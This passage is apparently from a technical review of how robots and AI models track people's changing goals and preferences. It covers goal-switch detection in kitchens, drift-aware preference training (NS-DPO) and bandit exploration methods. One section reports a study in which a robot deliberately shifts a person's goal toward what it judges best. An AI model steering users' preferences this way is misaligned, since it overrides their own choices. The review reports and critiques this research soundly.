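Doering and colleagues reverse the signs when they discuss these results. They give the change at 95 per cent of the walk as −1.02 for Extended BToM and about −0.03 for HiVAE, and they call HiVAE's change a mild improvement. The table's caption defines a change as the new score minus the old, and under that definition the signs in the table must be right. Extended BToM originally scored 0.393 at that point, so a change of −1.02 would give it a negative Brier score, which is impossible. If Doering and colleagues instead meant the old score minus the new, −0.03 means that HiVAE got worse. Under either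 convention, HiVAE got slightly worse and ToMnet was the model that improved.

HiVAE was also not the most stable model, since at least one other model's score changed less at each of the four points. At 95 per cent of the walk, HiVAE's error was about 30 per cent higher on the new walks than on the original ones. A model that was always certain of its prediction would get roughly the same averages if it were wrong on 5 per cent of the original walks and nearly 7 per cent of the new ones. HiVAE still had by far the best scores on the new walks. The next best model at 95 per cent of the walk was the LSTM, at 0.66. HiVAE was already the most accurate model before the walkers' preferences changed.

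### Why an outdated prior is a poor explanation

With 95 per cent of the walk visible, BToM's score worsened by 0.835, the second largest loss in the table, even though it was supposed to be the model that a change of preferences could not affect. It ended up doing worse than spreading probability evenly over the whole campus. If BToM has no learned preferences, an outdated preference prior cannot have caused this loss.

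Even if BToM did contain some record of past preferences, that would not explain the pattern of its losses, because an outdated prior should normally matter less as evidence accumulates. But BToM lost 0.064 with a quarter of the walk visible and 0.835 near the end. On the original walks, its predictions improved as the walker approached the destination, while on the new walks they were worse at 95 per cent of the route than at 25 per cent.

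The routes may have changed along with the preferences. In an appendix, Doering and colleagues call their use of shortest routes a key limitation and write that the next version of their simulator chooses among the five shortest, favouring shorter ones. They do not say which version produced the drifted walks. If the new one did, the walks would have included detours that BToM's assumptions about walking may not allow for. Each step off the shortest route would then count as evidence against the true destination. If each such step tripled the odds of a rival destination over the true one, five would multiply those odds by 243. This would make BToM's losses grow along the walk, as they did.

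The mix of destinations may also have contributed to BToM's loss. The new preferences may have sent more people to buildings that stand close together, which a model can still confuse when the walker is almost at the door. But this would explain all of the loss only if most of the new walks led to places on which BToM already did very badly. That could happen if many walkers' preferences shifted towards the same few buildings, but it is less likely if each walker's new favourites were chosen independently.

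A third possible explanation is that the recurrent networks overfitted to the old destinations through the likelihood rather than the prior. On the original walks, both networks improved sharply between 75 and 95 per cent of the route, when they could presumably recognise the approach to a familiar building. They improved much less on the new walks. A network that has seen few walks to a building may not have learned what approaching it looks like, and correcting the prior would only partly fix this. But this cannot explain why BToM also did worse, since BToM is not supposed to learn from past walks. Because BToM, Extended BToM, the GRU and the LSTM all lost the most near the end of the route, a difference in the walks themselves seems the simplest common cause.

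Extended BToM's losses exceed BToM's by 0.03 at a quarter of the walk, 0.23 at half, 0.21 at three quarters and 0.19 near the end. If the extension is only a learned prior, these differences might be the prior's contribution. They fall slowly after the halfway point, as expected, but the smallest is at the start, where a prior should matter most. Using BToM as a control also assumes that whatever hurt it hurt Extended BToM by the same amount, which nobody can check without knowing how the two differ. Scoring a refitted reference on the same new walks would give a direct answer.

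### Why HiVAE and ToMnet barely changed

A model that treats everyone identically can score the same before and after a large change because individual changes may cancel out. Suppose half of the walkers go to the library on 90 per cent of days and to the gym on 10 per cent, while the other half do the opposite. Then the two halves swap habits. Each walker's KL divergence is 1.76, well above the threshold of 1, but each building still gets half of the visits overall.

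Before any evidence, a model that has learned only the group's shares predicts 50/50 in both periods, for a Brier score of 0.5 each time. A model that has learned each walker's shares does much better at first, with an expected score of 0.18, but much worse after the swap, with 1.46. The first model's score stays the same because the model learned nothing about individuals. HiVAE's score may have changed little for the same reason, since Doering and colleagues do not report how much the campus-wide popularity of each destination changed.

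Cancellation would explain HiVAE's stability but not how it could identify destinations so early. It may have used the starting point. If each walker tended to start from particular places, HiVAE could infer who was walking, without being given an identity, and use that walker's habits. But the learned habits would go out of date when preferences changed, so HiVAE's error should have risen by much more than 0.03. Or some part of the input may have revealed the destination. That would explain the good early scores, the nearly flat line along the walk, the low false-goal probabilities and the small loss after the change. The paper contains no direct evidence of such a leak, but it reports no check that would rule one out.

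ToMnet's stability is also hard to interpret, because the outcome depends on which past episodes the network receives. A ToMnet that had learned individual habits should get worse if given walks from before the change, but could adapt without retraining if given recent ones. The ToMnet baseline improved slightly at every point, which fits either recent walks or a network that made little use of history. Its score barely moved between 75 and 95 per cent of the route, where most of the other models improved considerably, so it seems to have made poor use of the current walk.

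HiVAE predicted destinations far better than the other models on both sets of walks. But we cannot tell from the drift table whether HiVAE adapted to new preferences, or whether Extended BToM failed because it retained old ones.

### Other simulated tests

Doering and colleagues' follow-up study includes a test that comes closer to isolating a change in what walkers want, although they designed it for another purpose. Each walker's preferences are fixed in the main experiments. For this test, the researchers change the type of destination a simulated walker is after (from food to study, for example), generate a complete new walk and give the first half to the trained model. They do not edit the model's own estimate of the walker's preferences. The model predicted the new destination correctly 9.6 per cent of the time, both for walkers it had trained on and for new ones. It was right about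 36 per cent of the time at the same point on ordinary walks in the main experiment.

The drop is in the expected direction, but the true loss could be much smaller than 26 percentage points. The new destinations come from a type the walker had not chosen on that occasion, so they would often be less common choices for that person and harder to predict even with up-to-date preferences. The paper also does not report how the same training run did on unchanged walks. In a separate set of runs, the model's ordinary accuracy averaged about 20 per cent, for an unstated share of the route.

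The same model's goal predictor takes an explicit list of inferred preferences, which the researchers can overwrite without changing the observed walk. They replaced this list with the average preferences inferred from walks with a different purpose. Halfway along the route, this shifted about 15 percentage points of probability towards destinations of the substituted type. The effect was stronger when the model had seen more of the route.

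Under Bayes' rule, the effect of outdated preferences should instead weaken once the route clearly favours one destination. A trained network need not combine preferences and evidence in that way, so outdated preferences might do more harm late in a walk than early on. This makes an outdated prior harder to rule out as the cause of the late losses in HiVAE's learned rivals, but the case against it still holds for BToM, which applies Bayes' rule directly.

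The second study also includes a model that uses history in the simplest possible way, ranking destinations by how often the walker has visited them. It was right 12.3 per cent of the time, regardless of how much of the route was visible. The accuracy of a network that saw only the current route rose from 6 per cent at the first tenth of the walk to 51 per cent at nine tenths. If preferences had then changed, the first model's accuracy should have fallen at every point, while the network's should have changed only if the new destinations were harder to recognise. The study did not include that comparison.

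In Rabinowitz and colleagues' work with ToMnet, the training population determined how strongly the network relied on an agent's past behavior. Most of their goal-seeking agents valued one object far above the others. After seeing one such agent take a long path to a distant object, the network confidently predicted that it would seek the same object again. This inference was reasonable because the agents' preferences never changed, but it is risky for people. When the researchers trained one network on both predictable and erratic agents, it learned to infer from an agent's past moves which kind it was observing. Training on agents whose preferences change might likewise teach a network to account for such changes.

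Another group of simulated tests changes the list of possible goals. Elhadad and Mirsky (2025), in *General Dynamic Goal Recognition*, note that methods built for a predefined set of goals often struggle when goals keep changing. *GRAML* (2025) presents a network that learns to place action sequences with the same goal close together. When a new goal appears, the system stores the encoding of an example sequence for it, and later returns the goal whose stored example is closest to what it observes. This addresses the case of the student who takes up swimming, a new goal that a fixed list would miss. But the nearest example doesn't depend on how often she goes to each place, so if her preferences among known goals drifted, the system would still give the same answer for a given walk.

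Su, Polyvyanyy and colleagues (2022) study changing environments. They built a simulator for recognising goals over a long period and point out that people pursue the same goals through different actions when their surroundings change. For example, if a path on campus is blocked, the student still wants to go to the library, but the model predicts the wrong route. *Adaptive goal recognition using process mining techniques* (2024), by the same group, presents three strategies for keeping a recogniser up to date as the environment changes. If the drifted walks in the HiVAE experiment came from the newer simulator, that test changed both how people walk and where they want to go.

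## Goal switches in shared tasks with robots

A robot that helps someone cook or assemble parts has to detect within a few actions when that person switches goals. It then has to decide which of the person's earlier actions are still evidence of their current goal. People face the same problem when they watch one another, and experiments on how they solve it are a useful starting point for the robot studies.

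### How people judge someone who changes course

In the maze experiments by Baker and colleagues, a dot moved towards one of three marked goals, and participants rated how likely each goal was whenever the animation paused. Some mazes had a wall with a gap in it. The gap was the short route to goal B, so a dot that went round the wall was probably heading for goal A. At that point people rated A nearly twice as likely as B. If the dot then took a step that clearly led to B, they immediately switched to B.

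The fixed-goal model still favoured A after the turn because it weighed that one step against the whole detour. A model that used only the latest move was right after the turn, but just before the turn it rated A and B about equally likely, since the last few steps fitted both. The changing-goal model matched people's answers both before and after the turn.

In a second experiment, participants saw a longer path and then judged which goal the dot had in mind at an earlier point. The table shows how closely each model's answers correlated with people's in the two experiments, where 1 is a perfect match.

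| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal, in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Fixed goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The latest-move model scores almost as well as the changing-goal model in the first column because all the models agree on most paths. Nearly all the large errors come from the mazes with a gap. An average over ordinary behaviour can therefore hide the fact that a model ignores earlier moves or relies on them for too long.

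The best-fitting switching probability was 0.25 per step in the first experiment and 0.65 in the second, so a robot designer can't simply borrow one of these values. The instructions for the second experiment said that scientists were unsure how the moving figures decided where to go, which may have made participants more likely to see a change of mind.

These correlations measure agreement with people, not correctness. Baker and colleagues made each path by choosing a destination and a route, so the dot's turn to B after going round the wall was not a change of goal. In the forgotten-key example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the figure also wants the same gem throughout but plans badly.

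### Which past actions to keep

In a shared task, one action often serves several goals. Chopping vegetables, for example, suits both a salad and a stew. If the cook switches from one dish to the other, a robot that keeps every past action as evidence will have a list of actions that fits neither dish, while one that discards them all will no longer have a record that the vegetables are chopped.

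In *I've Changed My Mind*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) designed a kitchen robot to avoid both errors. The robot has a list of recipes and, for each one, many of the action sequences that would complete it. It keeps several subsets of the cook's past actions, each a guess at which ones still matter, and adds every new action to all of them. The robot assumes the goal is unchanged as long as at least one subset fits a known recipe, and infers a switch when none does.

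Suppose the robot knows three recipes. A berry smoothie needs berries, yogurt and the blender. A berry parfait needs berries, yogurt and oats, layered in a glass. A mango parfait is the same but uses mango instead of berries. The cook fetches berries and then yogurt, switches on the blender, and then starts layering yogurt in a glass. No recipe includes both blending and layering, so the robot infers that the cook has switched recipes.

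The robot now looks for a smaller set of old actions that fits some recipe once the newest action is added. It first drops the least general actions, meaning those that appear least often across the stored sequences for different recipes. The blender belongs to only one recipe, so the robot drops it first. The remaining actions fit the berry parfait. But the berries may have been only for the smoothie, so the robot also keeps a shorter set, with just the yogurt and the layering, which fits either parfait. If the cook next fetches a mango, the set with the berries no longer fits any recipe, but the shorter one still does. Ghose and colleagues let the robot track three sets at a time.

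The robot also chooses its own actions so that the cook's next step will help reveal which recipe they are making. It prefers actions that many of the recipes still under consideration need. In the example, it would fetch the oats, which both parfaits need. No action can happen twice in a session, so once the robot has done the shared steps, the cook is left with steps that only one or two recipes need. The robot plans three steps ahead, considers the five most likely actions at each step and takes two to five seconds to decide.

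With this method, the robot cannot detect a switch until the cook's actions stop fitting the old recipe. If the cook had decided on the parfait before fetching the yogurt, the robot would have detected the switch only when the layering began. This delay does little harm, because help with a shared step is useful for either recipe.

### The kitchen experiment

Ghose and colleagues tested the robot in simulation with 30 recipes for pasta, stew, salad, oatmeal, smoothies and parfaits. The cook could start with any recipe and switch to any of the other 29, which gives 870 ordered pairs. The cook and the robot took turns, and a session without mistakes lasted 28.7 steps on average.

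The first kind of simulated cook never changed recipe. The second changed once, at a random point, and otherwise acted perfectly. The third also changed once but had a 10 per cent chance of making a mistake at each step. Over about 14 turns, it would average roughly 1.4 mistakes and one real switch, so most of its surprising actions would be mistakes.

The researchers compared their method with three others. The main one, which they call Recursive Bayesian, is a filter by Siddarth Jain and Brenna Argall that, like the changing-goal model, allows the goal to change at each step. It waits for the cook to do something informative. The other two, Critical Decision Points and Information Gain Maximization, choose actions that should reveal the goal but assume it is fixed.

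Four measures recorded how well each method did:

- the number of steps from a switch to the first correct guess of the new recipe
- how far through the session the robot made its last wrong guess
- the number of extra steps that the pair needed to finish
- the percentage of steps at which the robot's guess was correct.

When the recipe changed, the new method found the new goal sooner than the other methods, stopped making wrong guesses earlier and was correct more often. It also needed few extra steps with all three cooks, whereas a robot that did everything wrong could double the length of a session, to about 57 steps. Ghose and colleagues acknowledge that the first measure, how soon a method finds the new goal, is the weakest of the four, because a method can guess the right recipe by luck. Random guessing among 30 recipes would have a 29 per cent chance of being right at least once in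 ten tries.

The results for the cook who never changed recipe make the comparison harder to interpret. With that cook, the new method and Recursive Bayesian both made their last wrong guess about halfway through the session, earlier than the two fixed-goal methods. The fixed-goal methods took longer to stop guessing wrong even when the goal stayed fixed, as they assume, so some of their deficit after a switch may have nothing to do with switching. Recursive Bayesian is a fairer comparison, but unlike the new method, it doesn't go back to decide which individual past actions still matter, and it doesn't try to draw out the cook's goal. We can't tell from the experiment how much each difference contributed.

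The design may also understate the value of keeping past actions. Every recipe follows every other equally often, so the cook's actions during the first recipe help predict the second only by ruling out a repeat. Those actions still help the robot interpret what it sees next. A cook who already has berries on the counter won't fetch them again, and a robot that had discarded the record of that action might take this as evidence against every berry recipe. Real cooks probably tend to switch to recipes that use what they have already prepared, in which case past actions would also help predict the new goal.

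The only test with a physical robot was a demonstration in which one of the researchers played the cook. The cook started a berry smoothie, then switched to a fruit parfait by adding yogurt to the glass instead of the blender. The robot soon ranked the parfait among its three most likely recipes and went on to fetch oatmeal, while Recursive Bayesian did poorly until the final step. The demonstration shows that the method can run on real equipment, but it involved only one planned switch by one person who knew the method, so it is weak evidence of how the method would do with other people.

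Ghose and colleagues limited each session to one switch to keep the trials comparable, but the method can handle more. A more serious limitation is that it needs a complete list of goals. If a cook improvises a dish that isn't on the list, no subset of the cook's actions will fit a listed recipe for long, and the robot will keep inferring switches to recipes the cook isn't making. The strict turns, with no waiting or repeated actions, are also unlike how people work in most kitchens.

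### Shared tasks with real participants

In *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (Huang, Mun and colleagues, 2025), ten people assembled parts with a robot. The person lined up the parts, and the robot pushed them together. The robot used a filter with a fixed chance of switching between intentions to track which part the person was working on and whether the person was reaching for the robot to guide it by hand. An additional check let the robot back off if it had wrongly inferred a request for help.

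In sessions with such false alarms, people needed an average of 178 seconds with the check and 202 without it, but the standard errors were 29 and 39 seconds, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The ratings are clearer evidence that the check helped. Participants rated the robot's understanding of when they wanted to cooperate at 4.7 out of 5 with the check and 3.7 without it. One participant reported feeling unsafe when the robot approached uninvited.

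Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) aim to remove the need for a fixed list of goals in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*. In their system, a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while a language model keeps proposing likely goals, based on the objects in view and the goals already completed or rejected. The system weighs each goal by how well the joystick movements match what that goal would require. It caps each goal's probability at 95 per cent, which keeps old evidence from overwhelming new evidence, much as including a chance of switching goals does. If the person's movements fit none of the goals, the robot stops helping and returns full control.

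Twelve people tried the system on tabletop tasks, and 11 preferred it to the three alternatives. They were about as fast and successful with it as when steering the arm unaided, but spent less time on the joystick. CASPER, an earlier system that commits to one guess and carries it out, often picked the wrong task, so people had to override it.

In both studies, most changes of goal were steps in a plan. Someone who finishes one part and picks up the next has a new immediate goal but is still following the same plan for the assembly. Tracking these steps is useful, but it is easier than recognising that the person has abandoned the plan, because finishing one step suggests that another is about to begin.

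### Learning how a person changes

All of these methods have built-in rules for how goals change. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) instead trains a transformer to learn the rule from people's behaviour. At each step, the network receives the situation, the person's action and the result, and estimates what the person now wants or believes. A formula converts each estimate into probabilities for the person's next action, and training adjusts the network to make the actions people actually took more probable, so nobody has to label the person's true goal. To keep the formula solvable, the researchers approximate the robot's movements and the person's rewards with simple equations.

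In one task, a simulated person steers a robot arm to put an object in one of three trays, but only the robot can detect that just one tray has enough room. The robot's movements combine the person's commands with its own. A robot that used the learned model pushed towards the free tray early on, and the person soon came to prefer that tray, so the robot needed to help less later. A robot that assumed a fixed goal, which the researchers call Static Assist, pushed too weakly to change the person's mind. It worked against the person for a while, then simply followed their commands. A second task, about how to approach a cup, had a similar result.

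Here the robot causes the change of goal, on the assumption that it knows best. Predicting how a person will respond to the robot's influence is a different problem from detecting that they have changed their mind for their own reasons. Tian and colleagues also warn that if real people are short-sighted or otherwise biased, the network may learn a distorted account of what they want, and the robot could then influence them in unintended ways.

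The tests with real people kept the goal fixed. Twelve participants supplied training data, and ten others were tested as they learned to steer a robot arm that drifted to one side. When the robot exaggerated the drift at first, people's steering came closer to the ideal than when they learned alone, although they didn't notice any improvement. This is evidence that a model can learn how people's understanding of a robot changes within a few minutes. The evidence on changes in goals and preferences comes entirely from simulated people whose learning rules the researchers wrote.

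### Why coping with a switch does not settle preference drift

Ghose and colleagues trained the kitchen robot's goal classifier on 10,000 action sequences for each of the 30 recipes, so no recipe starts out more likely than the others. The robot has no prior information about any particular cook, and the simulated cooks have no favourite recipes. The robot can rely for too long on evidence from earlier in the session, but it has no learned goal prior that could go out of date.

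After a cook's habits change, a robot with such a prior could recover from every switch within a few steps and still start most mornings with the wrong guess. It could also make the opposite error and treat a one-time switch as a new preference. If the cook abandons one smoothie because the berries have gone off, the robot would then guess wrong the next day.

A third experiment by Baker and colleagues shows that a model that handles goal switches well can still handle lasting aims poorly. Participants watched a figure make several trips to the same destination, in some cases passing through the same point every time, and then predicted its route from a new starting place. The model with a fixed goal and a possible stop on the way correlated 0.96 with their predictions. The changing-goal model, which had done best in the other two experiments, correlated only 0.54, even after the researchers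 extended it to make such predictions. It treated each detour as an arbitrary change of goal, so it predicted more arbitrary changes on the next trip. But the figure's habits never changed between trips, so the experiment didn't test whether people or models detect the end of a habit.

Some robot research does model change from one encounter to the next. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) includes a separate rule for slow changes, such as a driver becoming more aggressive after repeated encounters with an autonomous car. *AToM* (2025) keeps updating its model of how a person moves near a robot, because people may keep a large distance at first, when they don't yet understand what the robot will do. Both address the right timescale, but in these examples people change how they behave around the robot and may still want to get to the same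 places as before.

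## Training on preferences of different ages

Developers who train an assistant on people's choices may collect those choices over months or years, so the oldest can reflect preferences that people no longer have. The usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits one reward model to all these choices and then trains the assistant to produce responses that the model scores highly. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) criticises this procedure for treating preferences as stable judgments that people can give on the spot. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, add that using a single pooled model assumes everyone wants much the same thing.

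### Why a change looks like noise

The Bradley-Terry model is the usual formula for turning score differences into choice probabilities. Training finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that this calculation assumes people's choices all follow the formula with the same set of scores.

Suppose the student's record covers 80 autumn days and 20 days after her timetable changed. She would have gone to the library on about 64 days in the first period and 4 in the second, or 68 of the 100 days. A reward model trained on the whole record would score the library 0.75 above the gym, just as it would for someone who had gone to the library on 68 per cent of days all along. Without dates, the model can only treat the January gym walks as chance departures from a mild preference for the library, which researchers call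 label noise. More data in the same proportions would make the estimate more precise, but it still wouldn't match her preferences in either term.

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, start from a version of the formula in which the scores depend on time, the dynamic Bradley-Terry model:

P(A chosen over B at time t) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A(t) − r_B(t)))

This can describe the student correctly, with a score difference of +1.39 in autumn and −1.39 from January. But every day could have its own scores, so it is too flexible to fit without a further restriction. Son and colleagues limit the total amount the scores change over the whole record, without assuming when or how they change.

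### Discounting old choices

Their method modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. RLHF looks for the model that earns the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The penalty is a constant τ times the KL divergence between the two. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) sets out the step that makes the reward model unnecessary. At the optimum, the reward of a response equals τ times the logarithm of how much more likely the trained model makes it than the reference model does, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. If a person chose response a over response a′, the difference is

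h = τ ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)) − τ ln(π(a′)/π_ref(a′)),

where π is the trained model's probability and π_ref is the reference model's. Putting h into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss of −ln σ(h) for each choice, with σ(h) = 1/(1 + e^−h). Training lowers this loss by making the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one.

*Controllable AI* (2026) points out that the penalty limits how far the trained model can move but doesn't correct a reward learned from outdated choices.

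Son and colleagues want the reward at the present step, T, so they give older choices less weight. Their method, non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), minimises

−Σ γ^(T−t−1) ln σ(h),

where t is the step at which the person made the choice and γ is a discount between zero and one. The newest choices, from step T − 1, have a weight of one. With γ at 0.95, a choice 50 steps older than that has a weight of 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. As γ approaches one, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

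With a stronger discount, the estimate responds faster to change but averages over less data. The table shows estimates of the student's library share from 100 days of walks, weighted in this way. Her true share is now 20 per cent, down from 80. The last column is the standard deviation of the estimate.

| Discount per day | Average estimate if she changed 50 days ago | Average estimate if she changed 20 days ago | Random error |
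|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 50% | 68% | 4 points |
| 0.99 | 43% | 63% | 4 points |
| 0.95 | 24% | 41% | 6 points |
| 0.8 | 20% | 21% | 13 points |

If she had never changed, the undiscounted estimate would be the best of the four. A sliding window, which keeps the last few steps at full weight and drops the rest, has the same trade-off, because a short window gives a noisy estimate and a long one includes steps from before the change.

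Son and colleagues split the error of NS-DPO into a learning term, caused by limited data, and a tracking term, caused by changing preferences. They bound the regret, which is how much less reward the trained model gets on average than the best available model at step T. The bound is proportional to d√B/n^¼, ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of choices, d is the number of features and B is an upper limit on the total change in preferences. Sixteen times as many choices would therefore halve the bound. Without drift, standard bounds are proportional to 1/√n, so the same increase would cut them to a quarter.

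The guarantee requires the model's scores to be a weighted sum of fixed features, a much simpler setting than training a whole language model. The reference model's responses must cover the range of those features, and every time step must supply some data. Setting the recommended discount, 1 − √(B/(dT)), also requires knowing B, but nobody knows in advance how much real people will change. Each step brings a limited number of choices, so a larger n means a longer record. If preferences kept changing at a steady rate, B would grow in proportion to n and the bound would rise with more data. The bound is therefore useful only when change slows down or stops.

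### Tests with switched and blended labels

The first experiment used artificial preferences that stayed fixed for 33 steps, shifted smoothly for the next 33 and then stayed fixed again. Ordinary DPO did worst. NS-DPO kept its accuracy on new comparisons above 80 per cent for discounts from 0.5 to 0.97, a range that includes the recommended formula's value of about 0.94. The best sliding window was 33 steps long, roughly the length of the final stable period. Longer windows included conflicting choices and did worse, while a 10-step window reached similar accuracy but took more training.

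For the language-model tests, Son and colleagues took 10,000 pairs of responses from a public dataset called UltraFeedback and assigned each pair at random to one of 100 steps. One reward model, PairRM, chose the preferred response in the early pairs, and another, ArmoRM, chose it in the later ones and in the test. The switch came at step 51, 66 or 81. The researchers also varied the share of pairs on which the two reward models disagreed, from half to all. The weights show what each method had to learn from:

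| First step with new labels | Old labels as a share of the data | Old labels as a share of the total weight, at a discount of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 7% |
| 66 | 65% | 16% |
| 81 | 80% | 35% |

When the two reward models disagree on every pair and the switch comes at step 66 or 81, ordinary DPO trains mostly on labels that are now wrong, while NS-DPO gives most of the weight to the new labels. NS-DPO's accuracy stayed above 50 per cent in all these tests, and it beat ordinary DPO by up to about 20 percentage points when disagreement was high and the switch came late.

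A second test switched the labels from a score for helpfulness to one for safety. NS-DPO again did better, and its lead grew as the switch moved closer to the present. For this test, however, Son and colleagues calculated the discount from the date of the switch. For a switch at step 80, their formula gives a discount of about 0.77, so every choice made before the switch gets less than 1 per cent of the newest choice's weight. Anyone who knew the date could instead train ordinary DPO only on the choices made after it. That would have been a fairer comparison, but the researchers tried sliding windows only on the artificial preferences.

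In another test, the labels moved gradually from helpfulness to safety, and NS-DPO led by more than 10 points. (The printed formula for this schedule reverses the weights, presumably by mistake. As printed, the labels would jump to safety, drift back to helpfulness and jump again.) A further test used survey answers on global issues. The preferences matched those of people in the United States for the first third of the record, then shifted steadily until they matched those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil for the last third. The researchers kept only answers whose popularity differed between the two countries by at least 20 percentage points. NS-DPO scored above 60 per cent, and the undiscounted methods scored around 55. Adding the time step to the prompt made no meaningful difference to ordinary DPO, so dates alone did not teach the model which choices were outdated.

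On data with no drift, NS-DPO matched ordinary DPO. Discounting must still have reduced precision somewhat, but the dataset was large. With a discount factor of 0.95, 10,000 choices give an estimate about as noisy as 3,900 equally weighted ones. In a record of a few dozen choices by one person, the same discount could make the estimate noticeably worse.

All these language-model results come from a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, released in 2023. The accuracy figures are dated, and the gaps could be larger or smaller in current models. But the weights in the table don't depend on the model, and the same conflict would arise in a newer model trained mostly on outdated labels.

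Sun and colleagues propose to avoid retraining by giving the reward model a few of a person's recent choices as input, from which it infers their preferences. They prove that a simple version cannot always do this correctly from choices alone, even with unlimited examples. If each choice is coded as +1 or −1, someone whose scores for two options differ by 1 will average 0.46, while someone whose scores differ by 4 will average 0.96. The average roughly doubles while the difference in scores quadruples, so multiplying the average by a fixed number cannot recover both differences. Adding response times helps because they carry information about how strong a preference is.

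Sun and colleagues call this limit fundamental even for expressive networks, but they prove it only for a single-layer network with a linear readout. An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit recovers the strength of a preference from the same choices if there are enough of them. The harder problem is that there are only a few recent choices to use after a person's goals change.

### Why a system has to keep trying alternatives

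NS-DPO trains on a fixed dataset, so the resulting model can go out of date. A system that learns while people use it can adjust as their preferences change, but it usually gets feedback only on the option it picked. If it always picks the option it currently rates highest, it may never get evidence that the person now prefers something else.

The simulation by Gan and colleagues, in which every user's preferences are redrawn at round 250, shows how this happens. Each user has ten kinds of task, with six tools for each, and makes an average of 25 requests per kind of task after the change. The assistant with the table of success rates tries each tool once, then always picks the one with the highest rate. For example, the old favourite may have succeeded 20 times out of 25 before the change, while another tool failed on its only try. If the user then comes to prefer the other tool and the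 favourite fails 25 times in a row, the favourite's rate falls to 40 per cent. The other tool's rate is still zero, so the assistant never picks it again, however long the table keeps updating.

A bandit algorithm is designed to avoid this trap. Gan and colleagues use one that scores each tool by its estimated success plus an uncertainty bonus, which is larger for tools it has rarely tried. Once the tool it has been choosing starts to fail, that tool's estimate drops, and a rarely tried tool with a large bonus can overtake it. These are the accuracies on new requests at the end of the run, in per cent.

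| Assistant | Preferences stable | Preferences redrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, no history | 23.7 | 24.5 |
| Language model with last five successes | 24.7 | 26.1 |
| Language model with full log | 32.6 | 29.4 |
| Language model with the bandit's estimates | 25.7 | 25.6 |
| Success-rate table | 33.5 | 17.9 |
| Success-rate table, plus check for named tools | 42.2 | 29.6 |
| Bandit | 37.6 | 34.6 |
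| Bandit, plus check for named tools | 45.6 | 41.6 |

Replacing the success-rate table with a bandit cut the loss from 15.6 points to 3.0 without the check, and from 12.6 to 4.0 with it. The assistant that saw the last five successes lost nothing, but it barely beat the one with no history. The full log contains the same counts as the success-rate table, yet the language model that read it lost only 3.2 points. This may be partly because one request in ten names a tool, and a language model can follow such a request whatever the user's habits are.

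Gan and colleagues ran this test with one language model and give no error bars for the results, so differences of a point or two mean little. They also name discounting and sliding windows as the standard remedies for drift, but none of the assistants they tested uses either. A success-rate table that discounted or dropped old attempts might have recovered much of its loss.

Exploring alternatives risks worse results when nothing has changed, so many systems explore less over time. *PREFER*, for example, adds randomness when it selects review sentences for a summary, and reduces it on a fixed schedule over successive rounds. This suits a new user with stable tastes, but if those tastes change after a long time, the system will be doing little exploration that could reveal the change.

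### Forgetting selectively

*PEARL* instead explores more when its recent predictions were wrong. A small network predicts how a user will rate each candidate response, and the system picks the one with the highest predicted rating plus exploration bonus. The bonus is the network's uncertainty about that response multiplied by a running average of its recent errors for that user, so it nearly vanishes when the predictions are good. Each new error makes up 70 per cent of the average. If the average was 0.1 and the next error is 0.6, the average rises to 0.45, so the system starts exploring for that user after a single large error.

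The second part of the method adjusts the network's uncertainty. In an ordinary bandit of this kind, every rating lowers the uncertainty about similar responses, and nothing raises it again. If a user who liked short, formal answers now wants long, formal ones, uniform forgetting raises uncertainty about both length and formality. *PEARL* raises uncertainty only for the combination of features on which it made an unusually large error. The increase is proportional to the square of the error, and uncertainty never exceeds its level before any data was seen.

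The main test uses PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated responses from 21 language models. After training the network on half of each user's data, the researchers inverted the ratings of some users, so that the responses they had rated highest became the lowest rated. The table gives the average rating of the chosen responses, on a scale from 0 to 1, after ten passes through the remaining data. The greedy system keeps learning but never explores.

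| Users inverted | *PEARL* | *PEARL* without selective forgetting | Greedy | No updates | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.681 | not reported | 0.684 | 0.664 | 0.554 |
| 25% | 0.651 | 0.649 | 0.631 | 0.604 | 0.548 |
| 50% | 0.641 | 0.616 | 0.601 | 0.541 | 0.542 |
| 75% | 0.667 | 0.640 | 0.621 | 0.480 | 0.537 |

When the preferences of three quarters of users were inverted, the network that stopped learning did worse than random choice. *PEARL* did best in every test with drift and lost almost nothing when there was no drift. Uniform forgetting did poorly. With half the users inverted, the best sliding window scored 0.560, and discounts of 0.99 and 0.999 per interaction scored 0.581 and 0.614, all below the 0.616 from leaving out the selective forgetting.

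This later test is less favourable to discounting than the one by Son and colleagues, but the two methods discount different things. NS-DPO reduces the weight of old choices in training. The discounts tested against *PEARL* reduce the system's confidence, which affects how much it explores, while the network retrains on up to 2,000 of the most recent ratings. These discounts also act much faster. A discount of 0.99 per interaction gives a memory of roughly 100 ratings, spread over 1,500 users, whereas 0.95 per step in the UltraFeedback test gives a memory of about 2,000 choices. Half the users in the PRISM test had not changed, so most of what uniform forgetting discarded about them was still correct.

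The ten passes are a more serious limitation. After filtering, users averaged only about three interactions each, so the system kept receiving the same prompts and responses, whereas real users would have moved on. On the first pass, the greedy system led *PEARL* by 1.3 points when a quarter of users had changed, and the two were statistically tied when half had. *PEARL* was clearly ahead, by 4.7 points, only when three quarters had changed. When the change was gradual, selective forgetting added just 0.2 points after ten passes, so nearly all of *PEARL*'s 3.6-point lead over the greedy system came from exploration.

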